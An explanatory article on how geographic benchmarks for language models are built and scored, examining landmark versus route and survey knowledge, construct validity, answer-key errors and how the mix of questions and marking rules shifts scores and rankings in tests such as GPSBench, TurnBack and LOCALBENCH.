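# What distorts geographic tests of language models: landmark questions, repeated items and errors that cannot be traced

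## What geographic benchmarks ask and what their scores are taken to show

People often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where a town is, how far away it is and how to walk there. Researchers test how well the models answer by using geographic benchmarks, fixed sets of such questions with rules for marking the answers. The result is usually a percentage, which researchers tend to treat as a measure of a broader ability, such as "geospatial reasoning" or "spatial cognition".

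Suppose a model has to say which of four restaurants is closest to a given railway station. To work out the answer, it has to know where the station and the restaurants are, or find them on a map or in a text supplied with the question. It then has to compare four distances and answer in the form that the marking rule accepts, which may be a single letter. A failure at any of these steps scores zero, so the score doesn't show which step failed. A correct answer is ambiguous too, because a blind guess is right one time in four, and a model that knows nothing about the town could reasonably pick a restaurant called the Station Grill.

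### What a score measures

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon" of interest. For the restaurant question the phenomenon might be spatial reasoning, the task is answering questions about nearby places, and the metric is the share of correct answers. One question with its scoring rule is an item. The items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that somebody could have written. The ability behind them is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly in the way one measures a person's height, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. So a score is always indirect evidence. Construct validity is the name for how good that evidence is, and only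 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark had it. (The review stops in 2024, before most of the geographic tests described below.)

A confound is anything that affects the score other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Answer format is a common one, and 21.1% of the reviewed benchmarks require a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model. World knowledge is the more important one for geography, but whether it counts as a confound depends on the claim. Not knowing where a station is can hide a model's ability to compare distances, but a test of how useful the model is to visitors should measure that ignorance. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required knowledge separately first, then adjusting the main score, so that ignorance is not mistaken for bad reasoning.

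Most geographic items require some mix of recall, spatial reasoning and perception. Recall means producing a fact learned in training that the prompt (the text or images the model receives) doesn't supply. Spatial reasoning means working out a distance, a direction, a path or whether one place contains another from facts already available. Perception means extracting the relevant content from an image or drawn map.

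A language model can apparently be almost perfect at reasoning about distance and still be unable to recall the names of most places from their coordinates. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on latitudes and longitudes. One task was to compute the distance between two points from their coordinates, which needs no knowledge of the world, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 99.9%. Another was to name the city at a pair of coordinates, which is nearly all recall, and the best score was 23.0%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The naming task is harsh, though. The right answer for one point is Canidelo, across the river from Porto, and models often named a more prominent city in the right country or region.

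Researchers often use "reasoning" more loosely than this. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) defines geospatial reasoning as "inferring distances, containment, and other spatial relations over geographic entities". To infer these relations for real places, a model needs facts about them, from memory or from the prompt, so a low score under this definition could reflect missing facts, bad inference or both.

Error attribution means deciding whether perception, recall or reasoning caused a wrong answer. This can be difficult even for a very short item. In one GPSBench item, in the abridged form that the paper prints, the model has to choose which of Elsdorf, Itatim, Murray and Cianjur is closest to Titirangi, a suburb of Auckland. The answer key gives Murray. But Murray in Utah is about 11,400 km from Titirangi, while Cianjur, in Indonesia, is about 7,600 km away, so the key presumably refers to a Murray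 in Australia. A model that took Murray to be the one in Utah and got every location and distance right would choose Cianjur and be marked wrong. Truong and colleagues report this type of error with "Rye", which models took for the English town when the correct one was in Australia.

Controlling where the facts come from can make attribution easier. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gives the model a written brief on the surroundings of one location, then labels each claim in its answer by whether it came from the brief or from training, and by whether it is correct.

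### Landmark, route and survey knowledge

Several benchmark builders sort geographic questions by what they require, using a scheme from the psychology of navigation. The psychologists Siegel and White proposed it in 1975 to describe how people learn an unfamiliar environment, and Werner, Krieg-Brückner and Herrmann (2000) summarise it in *Modelling Navigational Knowledge by Route Graphs*.

Landmark knowledge consists of facts about single places. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is a landmark question. Route knowledge covers the ordered steps that connect places. Siegel and White thought of it as a sequence of decisions that a person makes on seeing particular landmarks, so a route question might be "On the way from the school to the library, which way do you turn at the bakery?" Survey knowledge is map-like knowledge of layout, distance and direction, and it lets people work out routes they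 have never taken. "What is the shortest way round if the street past the bakery is closed?" is a survey question. Siegel and White held that people acquire the three kinds in that order. Kim and Bock (2020), among others, dispute this in *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task*.

Researchers can test the three kinds fairly cleanly in people. In *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge* (2025), Ying, Hilton and colleagues had 45 adults use a map on a tablet to follow a route of about 700 metres through an unfamiliar Zurich neighbourhood, on three days within a week. The participants took three tests after each walk. For the landmark test, they looked at photographs of 16 buildings on the route and eight they had not passed, and said which they recognised. For the route test, they recalled whether they had gone straight, left or right at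 each of the 16. For the survey test, they drew an arrow from the starting point towards each building and estimated the straight-line distance. After the first walk, they got 53.75% of the turns right, where guessing gives 33.3%, and their arrows were off by 51 degrees on average, where guessing gives 90. Because the neighbourhood was new to the participants, the experimenters knew roughly what each person had had a chance to learn. Outside researchers rarely know this about a language model, since a street may appear in its training text ten thousand times or never.

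Werner, Krieg-Brückner, Mallot and colleagues (1997), in *Spatial Cognition*, presented a taxonomy of the same three kinds for navigation tasks by both people and robots. More recently, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and enhancing spatial cognition abilities of large language models*, built a benchmark around it and found the models particularly poor at constructing route and survey knowledge. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly.

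The benchmarks use these categories somewhat differently from psychology. *Using a picture (or a thousand words) for supporting spatial knowledge* gives the psychological version, in which a person with only landmark knowledge may remember that there was a library but have no idea where it stood. *TurnBack* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a building's address as landmark knowledge, although an address is a location. Truong and colleagues label as route knowledge the question of whether Canberra lies on the way from Gröbenzell, in Germany, to Dois Irmãos, in Brazil. The natural way to answer that is to picture a globe, which is survey knowledge, because nobody learns such a route as a series of turns.

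Benchmark builders also disagree with each other about which questions count as landmark questions. Luo and colleagues list "Is Clerkenwell Road on the north or south bank of the Thames?" as a landmark question, while Truong and colleagues label a question about whether one town lies north or south of another as both landmark and survey. All eight of the GPSBench tasks that involve real-world geography are labelled landmark, and five of them also have another label. The number of landmark questions in a benchmark therefore depends on who labels them.

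### The main kinds of test

Many geographic tests are plain text. *GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) pools 421,041 questions from twelve public datasets, ranging from simple facts to finding a path across a grid. *GS-QA* (Saeedan, 2026) has 2,800 questions produced from 28 templates, using Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. Coordinate tasks replace some or all of the place names with latitudes and longitudes; GPSBench has 57,800 such items across 17 tasks. For a route-instruction test, Luo and colleagues collected 36,000 walking routes in 12 cities, gave models the turn-by-turn instructions and had them write instructions for the walk back. Photograph tests include geolocation, which means inferring where someone took a picture. In *GeoArena* (2026), human judges compare the explanations that different models give for the same image,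 while *CityBench* (2024) combines street-view and satellite images with decision tasks in cities. Map tests, such as the 700-question MapEval, use a map or the information on it. Truong and colleagues note that in the 2025 results no model got more than 67% of MapEval's spatial-relationship questions right.

The marking rules vary as much as the questions do. In GeoBenchLLM a predicted coordinate is correct if it falls within a set radius of the true point, and the main score for pathfinding is the share of paths that reach the goal in the fewest possible moves. Saeedan includes measures of how far off an answer is in distance or angle. Truong and colleagues give partial credit for numerical answers. Their score is $1 - \text{MAPE}$, where MAPE is the mean absolute percentage error:

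$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\hat{y}_i - y_i}{y_i}\right|$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer and $n$ is the number of items. A model that overstated every distance by 30% would score 70% without getting any distance right, the same score as a model that picked the right option in 70% of multiple-choice items. Truong and colleagues put both kinds of result on one scale so that they can average and compare them.

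Researchers draw fairly large conclusions from numbers like these. The 14 models averaged 67.7% on the GPSBench tasks with real-world content and 57.8% on the tasks with coordinates alone. Truong and colleagues conclude that models are generally more reliable at real-world geographic reasoning than at geometric computation. But they label three of the eight real-world tasks as needing only landmark knowledge, so some of that "reasoning" is recall. Scores also held up when they added noise to the coordinates, and they take this to suggest "genuine coordinate understanding rather than memorization". However, a model that had memorised roughly where each country lies would probably cope with slightly wrong coordinates as well.

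Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that model size matters most for world knowledge, while "thinking" (extended reasoning before the answer) matters most for tasks that centre on reasoning. When they switched thinking on for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, its score on grid paths with several stops rose from 0.04 to 0.62. Its score for giving the coordinates of real places rose only from 0.39 to 0.43, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.72. The coordinate set has only 87 items, and the two models differ in more than size. But the smaller Qwen models, without thinking, scored only 0.01 and 0.14 on the same items, so the size effect looks real. Because the grids contain no real places, a single average over the whole benchmark would mix knowledge of the Earth with the ability to solve abstract puzzles.

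### Three complaints about existing benchmarks

Luo and colleagues justify their route test partly by saying that earlier benchmarks share three faults. They cite four studies in support but give no measurements at that point in the paper, so these are claims to be tested.

The complaint called "landmark overfocus" is that many studies rely on repetitive questions about landmarks, which play to the strengths of models trained on text. The examples given are GeoLLM, a study of how to extract geographic knowledge from language models, and a study that tested ChatGPT on an exam in geographic information systems. The complaint combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that landmark questions are easy for language models, that they take up too much of the benchmarks, and that they repeat one another.

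They use the term "premature survey inquiry" for testing a model's survey knowledge before checking that it has solid route knowledge, which they regard as a precondition for navigating well. They cite Mango, a 2024 benchmark of mapping and navigation. If they are right about the precondition, a failed survey question is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the overall layout or may never have learned the individual connections.

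Luo and colleagues use the term "vision confusion" for a problem with tests that use images, and cite *CityBench*. When a model gives a wrong answer about a street scene, the tester cannot easily tell whether it misread the picture or read it correctly but reasoned badly. They therefore keep images out of their main test and give the models only written instructions, with coordinates and the names of nearby landmarks.

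## Why questions about famous places favour language models

The claim that landmark questions are easy for language models rests on how the models learn. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and is adjusted each time to make the correct piece more likely. The words "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear together in guidebooks, news reports, novels and encyclopaedias, so a model is trained many times to produce one after the other. That training alone lets it answer "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", even if it has not learned where Paris is, what stands next to the tower or how to walk there.

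Few people write about an ordinary side street, and almost nobody writes down its coordinates. Luo and colleagues argue that models fail at routes partly because precise coordinates and obscure place names are so rare in web text that models have little to learn from. They also say that training gives no credit for a near miss. If the true latitude is 52.5167, they claim, training penalises a model as much for predicting 52.5168 as for predicting 90.00, because both are the wrong text. This seems overstated, since by their own account a model reads 52.5167 in four pieces ("52", ".", "516" and "7"), so a model that predicts 52.5168 gets three of the four right. Still, the training objective doesn't measure distance on the ground.

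Models may still have an internal map. Luo and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) indicating that models can form internal representations of latitude and longitude. But for a famous place, a model with an excellent map and a model with only the stock phrase would both answer "Paris", so the answer is almost no evidence about which kind of model gave it.

### Popular landmarks, ordinary places and coordinates

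Luo and colleagues ran a small landmark test before their route experiment, to show that models already know about landmarks. They asked nine models three groups of questions and checked the answers by hand. Popular landmarks made up 40% of the questions, "common" places 30% and coordinate questions 30%.

The popular group includes "How big is the white house?" and "Where is the British Museum located in London?". The common items include "What district of Paris is Rue Saint-Jacques in?" and "How many McDonald's are there in Toronto?". The coordinate items include one on the coordinates of any McDonald's in Toronto and another on the distance between 20 and 21 West End Avenue in New York.

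All nine models scored 100% on the popular landmarks. They scored between 40% (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and 81% (OpenAI's o3) on the common places. Five scored 0% on the coordinate questions, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 6%.

This fits the idea that accuracy depends on how much people have written about a place, but the groups differ in more than fame. Among the popular items, the age of the Colosseum is settled, but the number of McDonald's branches changes whenever one opens or closes. One of the common items requires a list of the streets that connect to Russell Square, which gives a model several chances to go wrong. One of the coordinate items requires naming the countries that a straight line crosses between a point in central France and another near Sochi, in Russia. That takes survey knowledge, however well the model knows landmarks. So some of the fall from 100% probably comes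 from harder questions. A cleaner test would use one question, such as how old a building is, for buildings that differ only in how often people mention them.

In the main text, Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to lesser-known landmarks, and in the appendix they attribute it to questions that need route and survey knowledge. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because a model that puts Rue Saint-Jacques in the wrong district may have a poor map of Paris or may never have learned that one fact.

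The sample items also suggest that the fame of a place matters less than how often people write down the particular fact. One coordinate item asks for the position of 317 Dundas Street West in Toronto, the address of the Art Gallery of Ontario. The gallery is one of the best-known museums in Canada, yet the five models that scored 0% presumably failed this item. The description of the test doesn't say how close a coordinate has to be. One model in GeoBenchLLM gave acceptable coordinates for 72% of real places, so the near-zero scores here may be largely due to street-level precision.

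Models can also make mistakes about famous cities when the question is one that people rarely discuss. HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, asked models for the direction from one city to another. Its paper *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* reports that they answered 87% of the straightforward questions correctly, but only 24% of those designed to expose a bias. GPT-4 struggled with the direction between Monaco and Chicago. Monaco is slightly further north, though most people would guess the opposite from the two cities' winters. The models are old by now, but the comparison is still useful because the hard questions include well-known places.

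The numbers reported for the landmark test are also inconsistent. Luo and colleagues give the size of the question set as 200 in the main text, but in the appendix they first give it as 100 and then describe the sample items as a selection from a pool of 50. With 100 questions, the common group would have 30 items, and no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives o3's score of 81% or DeepSeek R1's score of 78% (24 correct is 80% and 25 is 83%). A set of 50 or 200 would not produce 81% either, since 12 out of 15 is 80% and 49 out of 60 rounds to 82%. Partial credit could explain the scores, but the paper mentions none. Almost any correction would still leave a large gap between the groups, but it might erase differences of a few points between models, because one question in a group of 30 is worth 3.3 points.

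### What a larger share of famous places does to the score

The popular questions in this test are saturated items, meaning that every tested model answers them correctly, so they cannot rank the models. They still count towards an average. Luo and colleagues report the three groups separately, but a benchmark with a single headline score would combine them as

$$S = w_P P + w_C C + w_G G$$

where $P$, $C$ and $G$ are a model's scores on the popular, common and coordinate (geocoding) questions, and the weights $w$ are the shares of the three groups in the benchmark. With the shares that Luo and colleagues used, GPT-4o would score $0.4 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 57 + 0.3 \times 0 = 57.1$. If a benchmark builder raised the share of popular landmarks to 80% and cut the other two groups to 10% each, the same answers would give GPT-4o 85.7.

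| Model | Popular (%) | Common (%) | Coordinates (%) | Score at 40/30/30 | Score at 80/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 80 | 6 | 65.8 | 88.6 |
| o3 | 100 | 81 | 3 | 65.2 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 100 | 80 | 3 | 64.9 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 78 | 3 | 64.3 | 88.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 100 | 73 | 0 | 61.9 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 70 | 0 | 61.0 | 87.0 |
| Grok | 100 | 66 | 0 | 59.8 | 86.6 |
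| GPT-4o | 100 | 57 | 0 | 57.1 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 52.0 | 84.0 |

Every score goes up and the models bunch together. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-4o by 8.7 points with the first mix and by 2.9 with the second. Because all the models have the same $P$, the popular questions drop out of the difference between any two of them:

$$S_1 - S_2 = w_C (C_1 - C_2) + w_G (G_1 - G_2)$$

Cutting both remaining weights to a third therefore cuts every gap to a third. Llama 3.3 70B got three in five of the common questions wrong and o3 one in five, but someone who saw only the last column could reasonably conclude that all nine models are good at geography and that it hardly matters which one they use.

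### Naming a place from its coordinates

In Place Association, a GPSBench task, the model must name the city at a pair of coordinates. The question is the same for every place, which avoids one weakness of the landmark test. The places come from GeoNames, a geographical database, and all have more than 15,000 people. Truong and colleagues accept alternative spellings and also check whether the model at least named the right province and country.

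Across the 14 models, accuracy ranged from 59% to 97% for the country, from 26% to 73% for the province and from 1% to 23% for the city. Of the answers that named the wrong city, 80.4% still had the right country. (Truong and colleagues give GPT-5.1 12.9% for cities and GPT-5-mini 2.5% in one table, and the reverse in another. Their separate results for coordinates without added noise, 13.1% and 1.7%, suggest that GPT-5.1 has the higher score.)

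Countries are more famous than towns, but they are also much bigger. A model that can locate a point only roughly will usually get the country right and the town wrong, even if both appeared equally often in its training data. The drop in accuracy from country to town is therefore weak evidence that models do better on famous places.

The wrong answers are better evidence, because models often name a more prominent place nearby. Given the coordinates of Villanueva, in the Colombian department of La Guajira, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, a larger town in the same department. Truong and colleagues put Maicao 50 km away, but it is nearer 120 km. For Emure-Ekiti, in Nigeria's Ekiti State, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, the capital of neighbouring Ondo State, about 35 km away. Truong and colleagues wrongly count the state as correct in this example.

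An answer like Akure can be reasonable. If a model knows a point is somewhere in south-western Nigeria and has to name a city, the city people ask about most is a sensible guess. The task penalises this guess because its places come from a database, where a small town counts as much as a state capital.

Truong and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the database by giving them a place name and its latitude and asking for the longitude. They apparently hadn't, since their answers were within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time on average, and 12.4% for the best model. The published example asks for the longitude of San Diego at latitude 10.33384°. San Diego in California is near 33 degrees north, so this must be a namesake, and a model that gives the Californian city's longitude will be wrong by thousands of kilometres.

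Accuracy at naming cities also varies by region. It averaged 14.7% in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Accuracy at computing distances from coordinates showed no such pattern, ranging from 74.6% to 83.3% across regions. Truong and colleagues conclude that the regional bias comes mainly from uneven knowledge of places. That seems right, but East and South Asia are also densely populated, so a point there often has several towns nearby, and naming a neighbouring town earns no credit. Truong and colleagues cite a similar finding from WorldBench, a 2024 test of how well models recall national statistics, in which error rates were 1.5 times higher for Sub-Saharan Africa than for North America. The density of towns can't explain that difference, because WorldBench questions name the country.

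The most direct check would compare scores for large and small cities. Truong and colleagues sorted the places into three population bands (above 500,000, between 100,000 and 500,000, and below 100,000) but report no scores for each band. Even those scores would be an indirect measure, because population only approximates how often a place appears in training text.

Questions about obscure places can also be easy. In another GPSBench task, the model must match coordinates to one of four places with the same name, such as four towns called Nawābganj. The models averaged 99.5%. Each option includes its country, so a model that recognises coordinates in India can choose correctly even if its training data contained nothing about the town.

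### Questions about local life

Most of what residents know about a place is not famous and does not concern its coordinates. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tests this kind of knowledge with 14,782 questions about 526 counties in the United States. Of these, 6,120 come from census and other official data, 4,000 from local Reddit forums and 4,662 from local news. One question asks when a monitoring programme began to track Sperry Glacier, in Glacier National Park (the answer is 2005). Questions from the official data cover facts such as a county's median household income.

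The best result on the non-numerical questions was 56.8%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Without search it got 52.5%, GPT-4.1 got 47.0% and the small Qwen3-8B got 22.9%. Scores on the numerical questions were much lower, from 2.2% to 15.5%. A numerical answer counts as correct only if it is within 2% of the true figure. For a county with a median income of $60,000, the answer has to be within $1,200, so a model with a good general idea of how rich the county is would usually score zero.

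GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored 6.2% on the numerical questions, but GPT-4o attempted only 39.8% of them while GPT-4.1 attempted them all. If the accuracy score covers every question, which seems likely, GPT-4o was right on about 16% of its attempts. It apparently tended to skip questions about local figures that it would have got wrong, which the accuracy score does not reflect.

Gao and colleagues argue that these failures come from fundamental limits in how the models are built, rather than from gaps in knowledge. One reason they give is that larger models do little better. Among the Qwen3 models, the version with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 27.3% on the non-numerical questions, and the version with 14 billion scored 27.5%. But most of these questions ask for a single fact, and a model of any size will fail if that fact was not in its training data.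 Some of the facts cannot have been in GPT-4o's training data, which ends in October 2023, because the Reddit threads date from January 2024 to March 2025.

Gao and colleagues' other reason is that web search gives mixed results. They report that search raised Gemini's non-numerical accuracy by 13.6 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 11.4. The Gemini figure matches a comparison with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 43.2%. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, the gain is 4.3 points. On the numerical questions, search made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro but raised GPT-4.1 from 6.2% to 15.5%. If the models only lacked facts, one might expect search to help more. However, Gao and colleagues chose many of their sources because search engines index them poorly, so the searches may often not have found the answer.

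LOCALBENCH is good evidence that models know much less about local life than their scores on famous landmarks would suggest. It is weaker evidence that obscurity is the cause, because it has no matching set of questions about famous places. The Sperry Glacier question, for example, concerns a little-known fact about a famous place: the start date of one monitoring programme in Glacier National Park.

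The scores in this section are all from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better. The gains are likely to appear first on the common places and the provinces. Scores on the popular landmarks have no room to improve, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum score on countries.

### Whether the criticised studies ask about landmarks

Luo and colleagues cite two studies as examples of repetitive landmark questions. Neither fits the description well.

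In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) asked models to estimate statistics for a given location, including population density, household wealth, women's education and home values. The locations include American ZIP code areas and village-sized survey clusters across 48 countries. The model answers with a number from 0.0 to 9.9, after fine-tuning (extra training) on 100 to 10,000 examples with known answers. The questions are repetitive, since each task uses one template thousands of times, but none asks for a fact about a landmark, and most of the places are not famous.

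GeoLLM supports the idea that models access their geographic knowledge through names. Manvi and colleagues varied what the prompt contained and measured the squared correlation between the estimated and true values, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no relationship. For population density, with 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 scored 0.22 when the prompt gave only coordinates. Adding the address and the names of ten nearby places, with their distances and directions, raised the score to 0.73. Without the coordinates it was still 0.72, so they added almost nothing to the address and place names. In one example, from midtown Manhattan, GPT-3.5 rated the population density 5.2 from the coordinates and 9.0, the correct value, when the prompt included the names.

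The same experiment limits the argument about fame, because the models evidently contained usable, if coarse, information about many places that no landmark quiz would include. The best conventional method that used only the information in the prompt reached 0.34, so GPT-3.5 was presumably adding information from its training. On household wealth, with 10,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 reached 0.72 for locations in Africa.

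In the second study, *Towards Understanding the Geospatial Skills of ChatGPT* (2023), Mooney, Cui and colleagues gave ChatGPT a real introductory exam in geographic information systems (GIS), the software and methods that people use to store and analyse map data. GPT-3.5 scored 63.3% and GPT-4 scored 88.3%. The paper lists the exam's topics as spatial analysis, basic concepts of mapping, and data management. Such an exam tests a university subject, even if a question might mention a landmark. *Beyond Words* (2024) used a similar exam of 60 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which it treats as a test of how well models understand GIS concepts. GPT-4's result was also similar, with 52 correct answers.

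The exam may well favour the models because textbooks and course notes explain GIS concepts repeatedly, much as many texts describe the Eiffel Tower. *Correctness Comparison of ChatGPT-4, Gemini, Claude-3, and Copilot for Spatial Tasks* (Hochmair, Juhász and Kemp, 2024) tested the four chatbots on 76 tasks. As expected, they generally did well on GIS theory and spatial literacy but were weak at mapping, writing code and spatial reasoning. Luo and colleagues therefore have a point about tests that favour models trained on text, but they are wrong to describe the exam as a set of landmark questions.

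They also cite Bhandari (2023), *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, as evidence that models do well on landmark tasks. Bhandari asked models for the coordinates of cities, tested how they handled spatial prepositions, and tried to reconstruct the cities' relative positions from the models' answers. Bhandari cautiously concludes that a model must be both larger and more sophisticated to build geospatial knowledge from text.

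The best evidence that landmark questions are easy is therefore Luo and colleagues' own landmark test, and it applies only to famous landmarks. The two cited studies do not support the claim that such questions take up too much of existing benchmarks. Checking that claim would require agreeing on what counts as a landmark question, then counting them in a range of benchmarks.

### When recall is the ability of interest

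Defenders of landmark questions can argue that recalling facts about famous places is a real and useful ability. A visitor who asks where the British Museum is wants the answer "Great Russell Street" and has no reason to care whether the model used anything like a map. Truong and colleagues make a similar case for testing models without search or mapping tools, because some applications have to work offline, respond quickly or keep a user's location private.

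A benchmark in which 80% of the questions concern famous sights seems a fair test of an assistant used mostly by tourists asking about such sights, and for that use GPT-4o's score of 85.7 does not seem inflated. Fame becomes a confound when someone treats the score as a measure of spatial reasoning, because 80 of those points come from questions that a model can answer from familiar wording.

The score is also a poor guide to how well the assistant will recommend restaurants to the tourist. Famous monuments rarely move or close, so old facts about them are usually still true, while a restaurant can shut a month after the training data ends. VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark* covers such requests, with 345 prompts about finding restaurants, checking opening hours, planning routes and booking tables in more than 50 cities. The company tested four models, with and without web search, and checked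 every recommended place against Google Search and Google Maps. It warns that models will confidently send people to places that closed two years ago. VOYGR discloses that it has an interest in the result, since it is building a service that checks such recommendations for AI developers, but the failure it describes is plausible for any model that relies on recall.

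## How the mix of questions sets the score and the ranking

Adding famous-landmark questions to Luo and colleagues' test brought the models' scores closer together but didn't change their ranking, because every model got all of them right. When models are good at different things, changing the mix of questions can change which model comes first.

The weighted sum behind that result works for any benchmark. Suppose there are $K$ types of question. If type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the test, and model $m$ gets a fraction $a_{mk}$ of those questions right, the model's total score is

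$$S_m = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, a_{mk}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Accuracy on each question type depends on the model, but whoever builds the test chooses each type's share of the questions. A model that is more accurate than another on every type scores higher with any mix, but if each is better on at least one type, the shares determine which comes first.

### Two tracks with different leaders

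Each of GPSBench's 17 tasks has 3,400 samples, of which Truong and colleagues set aside 30% for testing. Nine tasks form a computation track, which includes converting coordinates between formats and finding the area of a polygon. The other eight form a world-knowledge track, which includes naming the city at a point and picking the outlier from five cities. Because the tasks are the same size, each track's share of the test depends on how many tasks were written for each, and the world-knowledge track makes up 8/17, or 47%.

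GPT-5-mini leads the world-knowledge track with 74.1% and scores 73.0% on computation. GPT-5.1 leads on computation with 84.4% and scores 72.0% on world knowledge. If $w$ is the share of world-knowledge questions, GPT-5-mini comes out ahead when

$$74.1w + 73.0(1-w) > 72.0w + 84.4(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ has to exceed $11.4/13.5$, or about 84%. With the actual mix, GPT-5.1 wins by 78.6 to 73.5. A benchmark with all eight world-knowledge tasks and only one typical computation task would put GPT-5-mini first.

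Still, either GPT-5.1 or GPT-5-mini would come first with any mix of tracks, because GPT-5.1 beats some of the other 12 models on both tracks and GPT-5-mini beats the rest on both.

Even GPT-5-mini's first place is uncertain. Truong and colleagues' scores for the eight world-knowledge tasks average 72.8% for GPT-5-mini and 72.3% for GPT-5.1, which would raise the break-even share to about 96%. The two models' city-naming scores are swapped between the paper's tables, and the higher one probably belongs to GPT-5.1. If so, GPT-5.1 also leads the world-knowledge track (73.6% to 71.5%), and no mix of the two tracks puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

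The mix of tasks within a track can matter more. On one world-knowledge task, grouping cities by continent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.5%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 96.5%. Yet Gemini named the right country for 97% of coordinates and Qwen3-8B for only 59%, so a problem with the format or marking of Gemini's answers seems a much more likely cause of its low score than a gap in its knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks sixth on a plain average of the eight tasks, but would rank first if this task were left out.

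Some tasks barely separate the models. On matching coordinates to one of four places with the same name, every model scored at least 97.7%, so nearly all its items are saturated. Scores on format conversion are lower, but all 14 lie between 86.1% and 90.4%. Most of GPT-4.1's errors on that task were mismatched precision, such as "30.43" where the key has "30.4". On polygon area, nine models scored 0.0%. All tasks count equally, so adding more like these would bring the totals closer together without revealing much about which model is better.

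Studies outside geography suggest that changing the mix of questions usually preserves the broad order of models but can easily change the top places. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, using questions from five sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual scores by up to 13.5 percentage points and in one case moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth. But the rank correlation with the original order (1 means identical) never fell below 0.87. *BenchScope* (2026) applied random weights to six general benchmarks and found that the leading model changed in 38% of trials. It compared thousands of models, so many were presumably close to tied. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing the mix of subjects in 1,000-question tests could reverse the order of two models even when the overall leaderboard kept its structure.

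### Regions, distances and marking rules

The choice of places affects the score, as the choice of tasks does. On the world-knowledge track, the GPSBench models averaged 75.8% on North American places and 59.6% on East Asian ones. At those accuracies, a test split evenly between the two regions would give an average of 67.7%, and one that used only North American places would give 75.8%.

Part of this gap may come from the mix of questions. Averaging the regional scores on the eight tasks gives 67.0% for North America and 62.9% for East Asia, a gap of about 4 points instead of 16. The gap is probably wider in the regional totals because they pool all the questions about a region, and the regions have different shares of easy tasks. East Asia scores slightly higher than North America on three of the eight tasks, including finding the nearest city.

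No way of choosing the places is neutral. About 37% of the cities in GeoNames, the database behind GPSBench, are in Asia. Truong and colleagues thought following the database would skew the results, so they set a quota of 25% for Asia in their global samples and raised Oceania from 1% to 5%. Weighting by population would give Asia nearly 60%.

The distance between cities also affects scores, because it is harder to say which of two nearby cities is further north. For one direction task, Truong and colleagues used pairs of cities on the same continent and cycled through four distance bands, from 200–500 km (which they consider the hardest) to 2,000–3,000 km. Dropping the 200–500 km band would probably raise every score.

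They expected a second direction task to be easy, because it supplies coordinates for cities that are usually on different continents. But the models averaged only 53.6% on it, hardly better than the 51.8% on the first. The answer key may be part of the reason. One example asks for the direction from a point in western Kenya to another near Coimbra, in Portugal, and the answer in the key is west. By the paper's own formula for bearings, the shortest path starts at about 321 degrees, which is closer to north than to west. Over long distances, the direction on a flat map can be quite different from the direction on a globe, so the test has to specify which one to use.

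The marking rule can change a score even when the questions stay the same. GPSBench averages percentage-error scores with ordinary accuracy, but it also lists pass-or-fail tolerances for several numerical tasks, and it's not always clear which rule produced which score. In one example, GPT-4.1's midpoint between two places about 4,200 km apart was about 8 km off. Truong and colleagues count this as a failure because the tolerance is 0.01 degrees. Scored by percentage error in the coordinates, the same answer would get about 99.9%. The 14 models averaged only 16.1% on this task, though many of their answers may have been good enough for most purposes.

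GeoBenchLLM has 17 sets of questions, scored by accuracy, median error, overlap with a reference text or the share of shortest paths. Because these measures differ, Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues don't average them. They count how many sets each model wins and measure how much it improves on the worst model. GPT-OSS-120B wins six sets, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B wins five with its thinking mode on.

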